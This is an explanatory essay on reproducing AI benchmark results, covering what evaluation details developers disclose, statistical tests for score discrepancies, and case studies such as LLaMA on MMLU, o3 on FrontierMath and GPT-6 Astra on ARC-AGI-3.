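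Developers have some understandable reasons not to release code. An internal harness may depend on private servers and be useless elsewhere without weeks of work. The code may also contain a scaffold that gives the company an advantage, or techniques for getting dangerous information out of a model. Paperwork also takes time, and Reuel and colleagues argue that asking evaluators to fill in new forms by hand duplicates effort and has not caught on in the past.

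An outsider mainly needs the parts of the protocol that affect the score, so the first objection is weaker than it looks. A developer can publish its prompts, settings, extraction rule and scoring program without publishing the software that distributes work among its servers. It can also have the harness write most of the settings to a file automatically. Keeping a scaffold secret is harder to justify when the developer advertises the score it produced. The developer could label that score as unverified and publish a second one, produced with a public scaffold, that outsiders could check.

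Code and prompts should normally be required, along with a written account of whatever the code doesn't record, such as dates and failed runs. For a simple test, a precise written description and the full prompts may be enough. An agentic test involves too many small choices for a written description alone to be reliable.

### A specimen disclosure

The following disclosure would be enough for a rerun of an agentic coding test. The model, benchmark and numbers are invented.

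| Fact | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-3, version 2026-08-14, through the developer's API on the standard service tier. This is the released version, and customers can use it until at least August 2028. |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Dates | 1–4 September 2026 |
| Test data | CodeRepair 1.2, all 400 items |
| Prompts | Full system prompt and template in the released files; no solved examples |
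| Sampling and length | Temperature 1, top-p 1 (no cut-off for unlikely tokens); 64,000 output tokens per reply; 200,000 tokens of context, with no turns dropped |
| Tools and scaffold | OpenAgent 2.3.1 with a terminal and a file editor; no internet access |
| Time and machine | 60 minutes per attempt; 4 processor cores; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, with a hard limit of 24 GB; at most 20 attempts at once |
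| Attempts | Three per item; the score is the share of all 1,200 attempts that succeeded |
| Failed runs | Nine attempts ended in API errors and the harness repeated them. Fourteen timeouts and six refusals count as failures. No exclusions. |
| Scoring | The benchmark's own software tests, which read the final files directly; no judge model |
| Result | 858 of 1,200 attempts, or 71.5% |
| Released files | Harness and scoring code, container images, and the model's output and score for every attempt, all in a dated archive |

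A developer that uses a judge model would add the judge's version, prompt and settings. For a multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of the options, the developer could leave out the rows on sampling, tools and the machine, but would have to state whether it adjusted for answer length.

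## How large a difference counts as a discrepancy?

An outsider who followed the specimen disclosure precisely would probably not get exactly 71.5%. Two runs of the same test often produce different scores even when nobody makes a mistake. A gap needs explaining only if it is larger than chance would produce, so the outsider first has to know how much scores vary between runs that follow the disclosure.

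### Why two faithful runs differ

Most evaluators let the model choose its tokens partly at random, so it may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds, running each combination ten times at each of two temperatures. The highest and lowest scores in each set of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Two attempts at the same item often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then led to different solutions.

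With the temperature set to 0, the scores varied at least as much as before in all six combinations, and the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because it changes the model's behaviour.

Some of the variation at temperature 0 comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the server, can change the order in which its chips add numbers. According to Thinking Machines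 Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), this effect of batch size is the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. An outsider with a downloadable model could accept that delay, but a customer of a hosted model can use the method only if the provider offers it. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers either don't let users fix the random seed,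 the number that determines a program's random choices, or don't keep results stable when their infrastructure changes.

Rounding can greatly affect scores on a small test with long answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of the score (roughly, a run's typical distance from the average) was 9 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics test with 30 problems, and 1 point on MATH-500, which has 500. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation on both tests.

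Judge models add variation because they can give different verdicts on the same answer. In agentic tests, the environment can also change, for example when a tool responds more slowly or a website has new content. A developer that repeats its test five times in one afternoon won't see most of these changes, so its figure for run-to-run variation may understate how much the results could differ when an outsider runs the test three months later.

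### How much variation to expect

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two kinds of chance in the usual standard error data noise (from the selection of items) and prediction noise (from the model's answers). If a model solves item *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the average of these probabilities over *n* items is *p*, then

$$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-p)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}p_i(1-p_i).$$

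The first term on the right is the data noise and the second is the prediction noise, the only one that affects a rerun.

Suppose a model averages 50% on 500 items. If it always solves half of them and never solves the rest, the second term is zero and every rerun gives exactly 50%. If it has a 50% chance of solving each item, the first term is zero and reruns vary with a standard error of 2.2 points. The usual formula gives 2.2 points in both cases, so it is an upper limit on how much reruns vary, as long as the items' results are independent of one another. DeepSWE-preview's score of 31.4% has a standard error of 2.1 points by the formula, but the standard deviation of its ten runs was 1.0 points.

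The amount of variation between runs also differs between models. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of programming contests, MiniMax-M2 received ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483 in three runs on the same problems, while Kimi K2's ratings stayed within 30 points of one another. An outsider therefore can't safely use one model's variation to judge whether another model's results differ by more than expected.

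### The LiveMCPBench reruns

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of four benchmarks for agents that use software tools. Experts reviewed 496 completed tasks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Many of these errors would recur however often the tasks were rerun. In one task from τ²-Bench, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the scoring program would reject that answer every time because it looks for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights.

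LiveMCPBench had the highest rate of disagreement, 29 of 95 tasks, and its scores were also unstable. When Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model on those 95 tasks 23 times, the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

This variation comes from the agent, which takes different steps in each run, and from the scoring. For each task, the default program first prompts a judge model to list the key points that a good solution should cover, then to decide whether the agent's work satisfies them. Both replies can vary, so the judge may grade the same work against a stricter list in one run than in another. People have written solution steps for the tasks, but the program uses them only if the judge fails to produce a list.

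Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two sources of variation, because every run had new agent work and new scoring. Measuring the judge's share would require storing the agent's work from one run and scoring it many times, first with a fixed list of key points and then with new ones. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, is weaker than the one recommended in the benchmark's paper, so a better judge might reduce the variation.

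The standard deviation of 5.4 points across the 23 runs is suspiciously high. By the usual formula, a score of 69.4% on 95 tasks has a standard error of 4.7 points, which should be the upper limit for reruns. Luck could explain the excess with only 23 runs, but even a standard deviation of 4.7 points would mean that the model had about the same chance of passing every task, with hardly any easy or hard ones. Something may have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool outage lasting hours.

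Most of the variation between runs can come from something other than the judge. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that also uses a judge, reports a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs of GLM-5.1. Automatic checks of whether the agent had finished the job accounted for 60.5% of the variance. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed those checks in every run, one always failed, and the other 16 varied.

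If the scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2, or about 7.6 points. A developer and an outsider who each ran LiveMCPBench once could easily get scores 10 points apart even if neither made a mistake.

### Comparing two runs item by item

Suppose a developer reports 80% on a public test of 500 items, and an outsider reruns the same items and gets 76%. With only these averages, the outsider would calculate the standard error of the gap as

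$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{500}+\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{500}} = 0.026,$$

or 2.6 points. The gap of 4 points is about 1.5 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96, and the outsider would put it down to chance.

Now suppose the developer has also published its item-level results.

| | Outsider's run right | Outsider's run wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's run right | 365 | 35 |
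| Developer's run wrong | 15 | 85 |

The two runs agree on 450 items, which therefore contribute nothing to the gap. If the runs differed only by chance, each of the other 50 items would be equally likely to favour either side, like a coin flip. Fifty flips should give about 25 heads, and here they gave 35. This comparison is McNemar's test. With *b* items that only the developer's run got right and *c* that only the outsider's did, the gap in standard errors is

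$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{35-15}{\sqrt{50}} = 2.8.$$

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in 150 sets of 50 flips, so the outsider has found a discrepancy that the averages did not show.

When there are few disagreements, researchers can calculate the coin-flip probability exactly, as in *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model. Other researchers subtract 1 from the difference before dividing, which lowers the 2.8 to 2.7. Both methods assume that the items are independent, so a test with several questions about each passage needs a correction like the one Miller used for DROP. If an outsider checks 20 correct scores, at least one check will probably give a value above 1.96 by chance.

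The first calculation gave a lower figure because it treats the runs as independent. Independent runs would be expected to disagree on about 172 of the 500 items. But a model tends to solve the same easy items and fail the same hard ones in every run, so two runs usually disagree on far fewer. The number of disagreements can't be worked out from the averages of 80% and 76% alone. If the developer's run solved 20 items that the outsider's run missed, and the outsider's run solved none that the developer's missed, the gap would be 4.5 standard errors. If those counts were 120 and 100, it would be 1.3.

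Developers should therefore publish the result for each item, with an identifier that outsiders can match to the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes the scores of all 19 models on every item, so readers can repeat its McNemar tests without running a model. Most developers would lose very little by publishing such a file, because it contains no code or prompts, and an identifier with a 1 or 0 beside it reveals nothing about the text of a question.

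The next best thing is the standard deviation of several runs. If the developer's runs had a standard deviation of 1.0 point and the outsider's varied as much, the standard error of the gap would be 1.4 points, and a 4-point gap would again be 2.8 standard errors. But a handful of averages gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and item-level results from the same runs give a much better one. In an example by Wang with 100 items and five runs, using item-level results made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller.

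Repeating the test also makes smaller discrepancies detectable. If each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the developer and the outsider would each need about nine runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points. Few outsiders could afford that many runs of an expensive agentic test.

### Agreement within a margin

An outsider's result that doesn't differ significantly from the developer's score doesn't confirm that score, because the outsider may have had too little data to detect a difference. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports no significant difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on any of the German question sets, using McNemar's test. For one of those sets, the 95% interval for the difference extended about 25 points either way.

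An outsider can show that two scores agree only if the whole interval for the difference between them lies within a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. The table applies a margin of 3 points to four invented reruns. In each, the rerun and the original run disagree on a tenth of the items.

| Items | Only developer's run right | Only outsider's run right | Gap and 95% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Shown to agree within 3 points? |
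|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) | No | No |
| 500 | 35 | 15 | 4.0 (1.3 to 6.7) | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 105 | 95 | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 275 | 225 | 1.0 (0.1 to 1.9) | Yes | Yes |

The first rerun is inconclusive because it found no significant difference, but the developer's score could still be 10 points too high. The last rerun found a real difference that is too small to matter. Significance tests on small samples would rarely detect a discrepancy, so a developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment would prefer outsiders to use them.

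The outsider has to set the margin before seeing the result, because afterwards anyone can choose one that gives the answer they want. The developer could propose 7 points after the second rerun and declare its score confirmed, while a critic could propose 1 point after the third and declare that score unconfirmed. The outsider could publish the margin before starting, or the developer could state one when it publishes its score.

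The choice of margin should depend on how people will use the score. If a developer claims to lead its nearest rival by 2 points, a margin of 3 points is too wide to test that claim. If a company only needs a model that scores above 60% and the developer reports 84%, a margin of 10 points is strict enough.

Variation between runs limits how closely anyone can show that two results agree. With LiveMCPBench's standard deviation of 5.4 points, the developer and the outsider would each need at least 25 runs to show agreement within 3 points, even if their averages were identical. On a benchmark like that, a tenth of a point is too precise for a developer to report or for an outsider to promise to check.

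### No single definition of success

Researchers in other sciences have argued about this for years without settling on one measure. Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, examined 49 large projects that repeated earlier research, mostly in the social sciences, along with papers about methods, and found 50 different metrics. Only 23 of the projects clearly defined reproducibility. Most used several metrics, and one used 12. Thirty-two projects checked whether results agreed in statistical significance, 35 compared effect sizes and 14 relied at least partly on someone's judgement.

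The same scores can count as a match under one metric and a discrepancy under another. The next table reuses the developer's 80% and the outsider's 76% on 500 items, and adds a rival model that scored 70%. The first three criteria are adapted from projects in the review.

| Criterion | Result | Reproduced? |
|---|---|---|
| The model still beats its rival by a significant amount | 76% against 70%, or 2.1 standard errors | Yes |
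| The developer's score lies in the outsider's 95% interval | Interval of 72.3% to 79.7% | No |
| The outsider's score lies in the range one would predict from the developer's | Range of about 75% to 85% | Yes |
| McNemar's test finds no significant difference | 2.8 standard errors | No |
| The scores agree within 5 points | Interval for the gap of 1.3 to 6.7 points | Not shown |

The second and third criteria disagree because the second allows for chance only in the outsider's score, while the third allows for it in both scores. Neither accounts for the items being the same. The third is a reasonable check on a facsimile if the facsimile's items are as hard as the originals. For a rerun, McNemar's test is much better at detecting a discrepancy.

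According to FORRT's *Quantifying reproducibility*, a summary by researchers who worked on the review, no metric is best for every purpose, and researchers should choose one that suits their goals and explain the choice. A buyer choosing between the two models might need only the first criterion, since the ranking was the same in the rerun. Someone who wants to know whether the developer reported its score accurately needs McNemar's test and a margin. In either case the outsider should name the criterion, like the margin, before the rerun, because otherwise both the developer and its critics could find one among the five that supports them.

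## How is a discrepancy traced to its cause?

A discrepancy between two results probably isn't due to luck, but an outsider can't identify its cause from the scores alone. People who download open models run into this problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, sorted 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Twelve threads dealt with benchmarks, and in about half of those, people had trouble reproducing a published score. One user got 66.64 on a test where they expected 68.4. Another wrote their own prompt for Fuyu-8B, a model that answers questions about images, scored 20.2 and asked the developer for its script.

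Half a dozen threads can't show how often reproduction fails, because people whose reruns work have little reason to post. Liu and colleagues also looked only at models with at least 50 threads, and they didn't investigate what caused the differences. The first user may not have found a real discrepancy, since chance could easily produce a 1.8-point gap on a test with 500 items, though hardly on one with 10,000.

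### A procedure in six steps

The order proposed below is based largely on how researchers traced the discrepancies in the four cases later in this section. It starts with checks that need only files and leaves the expensive reruns until few possible causes remain.

| Step | What the outsider asks | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Items | Did both runs use the same items? | The benchmark's version and an identifier or hash for every item used |
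| 2. Model and settings | Did both runs use the same model, provider, harness and settings? | The protocol facts in the specimen disclosure |
| 3. Item-level results | On which items do the scores differ? | The score on every item |
| 4. Answers | Why do the scores differ on those items? | The model's full output, the answer the harness extracted and any error messages |
| 5. One change at a time | Does changing a suspected cause remove the gap? | Code that runs, and access to the model |
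| 6. The developer | What do the files leave open? | Its records of the run, and a person who can answer questions |

Before starting, the outsider should save a dated copy of the developer's claim, because it may change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% in a copy from 5.20 that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the next day. Whether an outsider's measurement of 4.2% confirmed or contradicted the post would have depended on when they read it. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These percentages match 36, 32 and 34 problems out of 41, so a difference of four problems moved the score by almost ten points.

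OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, scaffold and run. Scores do generally vary this way, but that doesn't explain any particular change. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, would like companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score.

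The first step is to check that both runs used the same questions, because later comparisons mean little if they didn't. The outsider should match questions by their text, since two files can give the same number to different questions. Once the questions match, the pattern of disagreements often suggests where to look for the cause. If the outsider's extra failures are mostly on questions that need long answers, an output limit may have cut the answers off. If the extra failures are all in one subject, that subject's data file may be faulty.

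Reading the answers matters because a zero can result from a wrong answer, a refusal, an empty reply or a server error. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of the 290 problems still ended in errors after at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them as incorrect. The model scored 10%. If it had solved those 21 at the same rate as the others, its score would have risen by less than a point. With the same share of errors, a model that solves 80% of a test would have had its score lowered by almost six points.

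After changing a setting, the outsider should rerun all the items or a random sample of them, not only those on which the scores differed. Some of those differences were due to chance and would disappear in any rerun, so the change would seem to work even if it did nothing.

Changing one element at a time can also miss causes that work only in combination. Suppose the developer prompts for long reasoning with a generous output limit, while the outsider prompts for a short answer with a tight limit. Raising the outsider's limit alone has no effect because the model still answers briefly, and changing the prompt alone has no effect because the limit cuts the reasoning off. Testing every combination of the two settings takes four runs.

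Sometimes asking whoever ran the evaluation explains the discrepancy immediately. ykoreeda (2023, *MMLU reproducibility issue*) tried to reproduce results from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, but averaging the subject scores didn't give the published MMLU figure. The leaderboard's staff replied that they processed the results further after the harness had finished. Asking comes last in the table because by then the outsider can ask a specific question, but anyone stuck at step 1 because they lack an item list should ask at that point.

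### What "resolved" should mean

The 2023 index requires enough protocol detail that discrepancies can be "resolved", but it doesn't define that word. Naming a plausible cause shouldn't count as resolving a discrepancy, because two evaluations nearly always differ in several ways. An outsider who used a different prompt, a different server and a shorter time limit than the developer could blame any of the three.

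A discrepancy should count as resolved only when someone changes the suspected cause in one of the runs, keeps everything else the same, and finds that the scores now agree within the margin set beforehand. If the change shrinks a gap of 10 points to 4, it has explained 6 points, and the other 4 are still unexplained.

This test can still mislead, because someone who tries 20 prompts may find one that matches the developer's score by luck. To guard against that, the outsider can apply the same change to a second model, or make the opposite change in the other run and see whether the gap appears there.

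Arithmetic alone can explain some discrepancies. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the repository from which Reuel and colleagues took their data, gives an example with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 in one program and 8.79 in another. The total prediction error was the same, but the first program divided it by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words. Anyone who knows both counts can convert one figure into the other without running the model.

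Finding the cause of a discrepancy doesn't always show which score is correct. When two methodologically valid runs conflict, Batzner and colleagues keep both records and don't choose between them. That seems right for cases like the perplexity scores, where both programs did what they were meant to do. But if one run contained a mistake, such as a wrong answer key, finding it shows which score to discard.

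### LLaMA 65B on MMLU

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face looked for the cause. The company ran eight models on the same questions with three programs: the benchmark developers' original code, which Meta had adapted; HELM, a harness from Stanford; and the leaderboard's version of lm-eval. Four of the models show the pattern.

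| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Hugging Face compared the prompts first. lm-eval left out the opening line that names the subject, and it put the word "Choices" before the options. Both lm-eval and HELM added the word "Question", which the original code didn't use.

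The scoring differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM took the model's most probable next token and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter. lm-eval compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and its text.

In the table, HELM and the original code gave LLaMA almost identical scores, so the word "Question" and HELM's stricter treatment of stray tokens probably mattered little, unless their effects cancelled out. The remaining possible causes are the missing subject line, the word "Choices" and the scoring of complete answers.

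No fixed correction would have repaired the leaderboard, because lm-eval's version lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points but raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by 7. It also ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA 65B, while the other two programs ranked it below. Hugging Face points out that someone who had trained a perfect copy of LLaMA 65B and tested it with lm-eval could easily have concluded that the training had gone wrong.

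Volunteers then rewrote lm-eval's MMLU code to follow the original, and the new version's scores matched the original's. Together, the changes explain the discrepancy, but Hugging Face didn't measure the effects of the prompt and the scoring separately. It also didn't consider the order of the five solved examples, which could differ between programs.

A tokenization error may also have contributed to the 15-point gap. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a user reported that the harness had been splitting LLaMA's text into tokens incorrectly. A later version would give LLaMA-based models around 5 more points on average. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the gap this error caused.

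Meta had made the search harder than necessary. A user in another thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, said that Meta mentioned custom prompts but didn't disclose them. Outsiders could still run the comparison themselves because they had the model's weights and the benchmark's original code, and members of the LLaMA team answered Hugging Face's questions.

Outsiders had less information about Google's Gemini evaluation. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that researchers measured Gemini's score at 65.22% with five solved examples, while Google's paper gave 71.8%. It also says that many papers describe their prompts in too little detail for anyone to recreate them. Without those details, an outsider cannot get past step 2.

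### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath when it demonstrated o3 in December 2024, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2% at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 had reached this level in "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Dataconomy, 2025), meaning that OpenAI had let the model use a great deal of computing power on each problem. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%.

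The two runs already differed at step 1. Epoch AI used 290 private problems from the February 2025 version, and believes OpenAI may have used 180 from the November 2024 version. A model that scored 25% on 180 problems would have solved 45. If all 180 were among Epoch's 290 and the model solved the same 45 and no others, its score would fall to 15.5%.

Epoch's 290 problems exclude ten that it made public. If all ten came from the earlier 180 and o3 had solved every one, the figure would fall to 12%, which is close enough to 10% that chance could explain the difference. But both calculations assume that o3 would fail all the additional problems, which is unlikely unless they were much harder. The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap.

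The models differed too. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release. ARC Prize called the public o3 "a different model" tuned for chat and product use, and said every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version more for speed and real-world use. ARC Prize then tested the released o3 on its own puzzles, where it did significantly worse than the December version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The change of model is therefore a strong candidate for the cause of the discrepancy, though puzzle results can't show how much it lowered the mathematics score.

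Epoch suggests two more possible causes of the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold internally, or more computing power per problem. Epoch's change log supports the second explanation. In November 2025, Epoch raised the number of tokens a model may use tenfold because models were increasingly hitting the limit, and it had tested o3 under the old limit. Anyone with access to the problems and the released o3 could run the model under both limits and measure this part of the gap directly.

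The discrepancy has several good explanations, but it is unresolved because nobody has published a test that separates them. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs and couldn't compare the two sets of answers. It was in the same position with o3-mini, a smaller model for which OpenAI reported 32%. "We lack full insight into their methods," Epoch wrote in a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

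The item-level comparison would have been easy here because Epoch and OpenAI both had the problems. OpenAI could have sent Epoch a list of the problems o3 solved, identified by number, without revealing anything to the public. Epoch could then have compared the two runs on the problems they shared. The two organisations used a better arrangement for a later system, ChatGPT Agent, in which OpenAI conducted 16 runs and Epoch graded the answers. This lets a developer use its own scaffold while someone else decides which answers are right.

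OpenAI's 25% may have been correct. According to Dataconomy, Epoch noted that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's 10%. But people who bought access to o3 could not expect it to solve a quarter of the problems.

### The HELM reruns

Batzner and colleagues traced discrepancies in much more detail because they had the records of both runs. They reran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks and compared each item's scores with HELM's published scores. HELM's results don't come from the models' developers, but tracing works the same way. They matched items using a hash of each prompt and its correct answer. Of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, 39 had matching items.

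The other three were all on Entity-Matching, a test that uses pairs of product listings. Both runs had 1,000 items, numbered in the same way, but they shared no prompts. HELM puts the pairs in a table and samples them with a fixed random seed, which picks the same positions every time. A newer version of pandas, a Python table library, had put the rows in a different order, so those positions held different pairs.

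Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM's own code in two software environments. The old one produced the published items, and the new one produced the items they had obtained. This almost fully explains the discrepancy, because switching environments in either direction switches the items, but the environments also had different versions of another library, numpy. If the researchers had matched items by number, they would have compared scores on unrelated questions without noticing.

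Pythia had the largest discrepancy among the matched results, on a test of reasoning from facts and rules written in ordinary English. It scored 0 in HELM's records and low, but above 0, in the rerun. The published outputs were all empty, but HELM's lower-level logs contained the model's replies, each of which began with a line break. The harness was set to stop at the first line break, so it discarded everything that followed and scored an empty answer.

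This explains the zeros but not the line breaks. HELM had sent its prompts to a hosting company, Together.ai, while Batzner and colleagues ran the model locally with Hugging Face's software. The hosting service is a good candidate for the cause of the line breaks, but Batzner's team did not rerun the test there to check. If the old logs still contain the text after each line break, an easier experiment may be to remove the break and score the rest.

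On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the item scores agreed in about 92% of cases for all three models. The settings allow a lot of randomness, with a temperature of 1 and five answers per question, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a probability *p* of getting a given item right in each run, two runs give the same score with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If *p* is 4% on every item, the two runs would agree 92.3% of the time, so chance can produce agreement of about 92%.

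But the records also show a difference in protocol. HELM's settings specify five answers per question, yet its files contain only one, while the rerun's files contain all five. One of the scores counts a question as correct if any of the five answers is right. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 9.6%. Batzner and colleagues consider the results consistent with random variation between a run with one answer and a run with five. Counting how many of the disagreements favoured the rerun would show how much the extra answers mattered.

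Several other combinations also didn't fully agree. In spot checks, the questions were the same and so were most of the answers, with the real changes mostly in Pythia. The researchers suspect the software that ran the models, but they can't rule out a different checkpoint, lower numerical precision or different tokenization. Because HELM's records don't fully describe the old servers, a rerun can produce differences that nobody can explain, even with both sets of outputs.

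### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, and a model scores higher by solving them in fewer actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with a harness called Standard and 99.9% on the same games with one called Provider Adapter.

Those two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, because ARC Prize chose the best result for each harness. Comparing the two harnesses at the same effort isolates the effect of the harness.

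| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarises long conversations.

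OpenAI had traced the same cause about five weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff read Sol's attempts after it had done surprisingly badly. They noticed that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. After OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

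Both experiments show that switching the harness creates or removes the gap, so the harness explains the discrepancy, but neither shows how much each of its features contributes. OpenAI reports that Sol thought less before each move and learned better once it kept its reasoning, and that compaction raised the score further, but it gives no separate score for either change. OpenAI also measured the conversation limit in tokens instead of characters, a third change that it considers unimportant.

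In the last row of the table, where the effort is set to "none", the adapter still raises the score by 61.5 points. If Astra does no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to keep, so compaction or some other part of the adapter would have to account for the rise. Two more runs at the same effort, one with each feature alone, would settle the question. They would be expensive, as the existing runs at maximum effort cost about $26,000 and $17,000. It is also unclear why Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning on the Standard harness.

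Readers who didn't know about the two harnesses compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those were the figures that spread, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that it printed them side by side itself. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. An outsider who took the 99.9% from OpenAI's launch post and ran Astra on the Standard harness would have found a discrepancy of about 37 points even though nobody had made a mistake.

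Two smaller discrepancies remain. The Next Web notes that François Chollet of ARC Prize gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, and nobody has said why. Forlini reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists had Astra at 98.6%, while the live post had 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's score at maximum effort, and OpenAI says in the post that it reports the best score at any effort. OpenAI may have switched to the better result at high effort, but it told Forlini only that changes between draft and final version are normal.

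### When the gap stays unexplained

If the scores still differ after all six steps, the outsider can conclude that the developer hasn't disclosed enough for others to reproduce its score. Readers then shouldn't expect the model to reach that score in their own work. The outsider's result is the better guide for readers whose conditions resemble the outsider's. Neither score has been shown to be wrong, and the outsider should publish both, along with the causes ruled out and those still possible.

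Innocent causes can produce gaps of any size, so a gap alone doesn't show that the developer misreported anything. An outsider who had accused Meta of inflating LLaMA's score would have been wrong, because the leaderboard's software was the version that differed from the others. HELM's published zeros made Pythia look worse than it was, and a software update accidentally replaced 1,000 test items. Without logs and old software to examine, researchers could not have explained either problem or distinguished the results from invented ones.

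An outsider needs other evidence to accuse a developer of misreporting. The developer's stored answers might not match its published score, or its records might show that it tested a different model from the one it named. Someone inside the company might also admit to the misreporting. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had inflated its Llama 4 scores by using an internal version of the model. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Rerunning the tests on the public model could have shown that its scores were lower, as Epoch found for o3, but not why.

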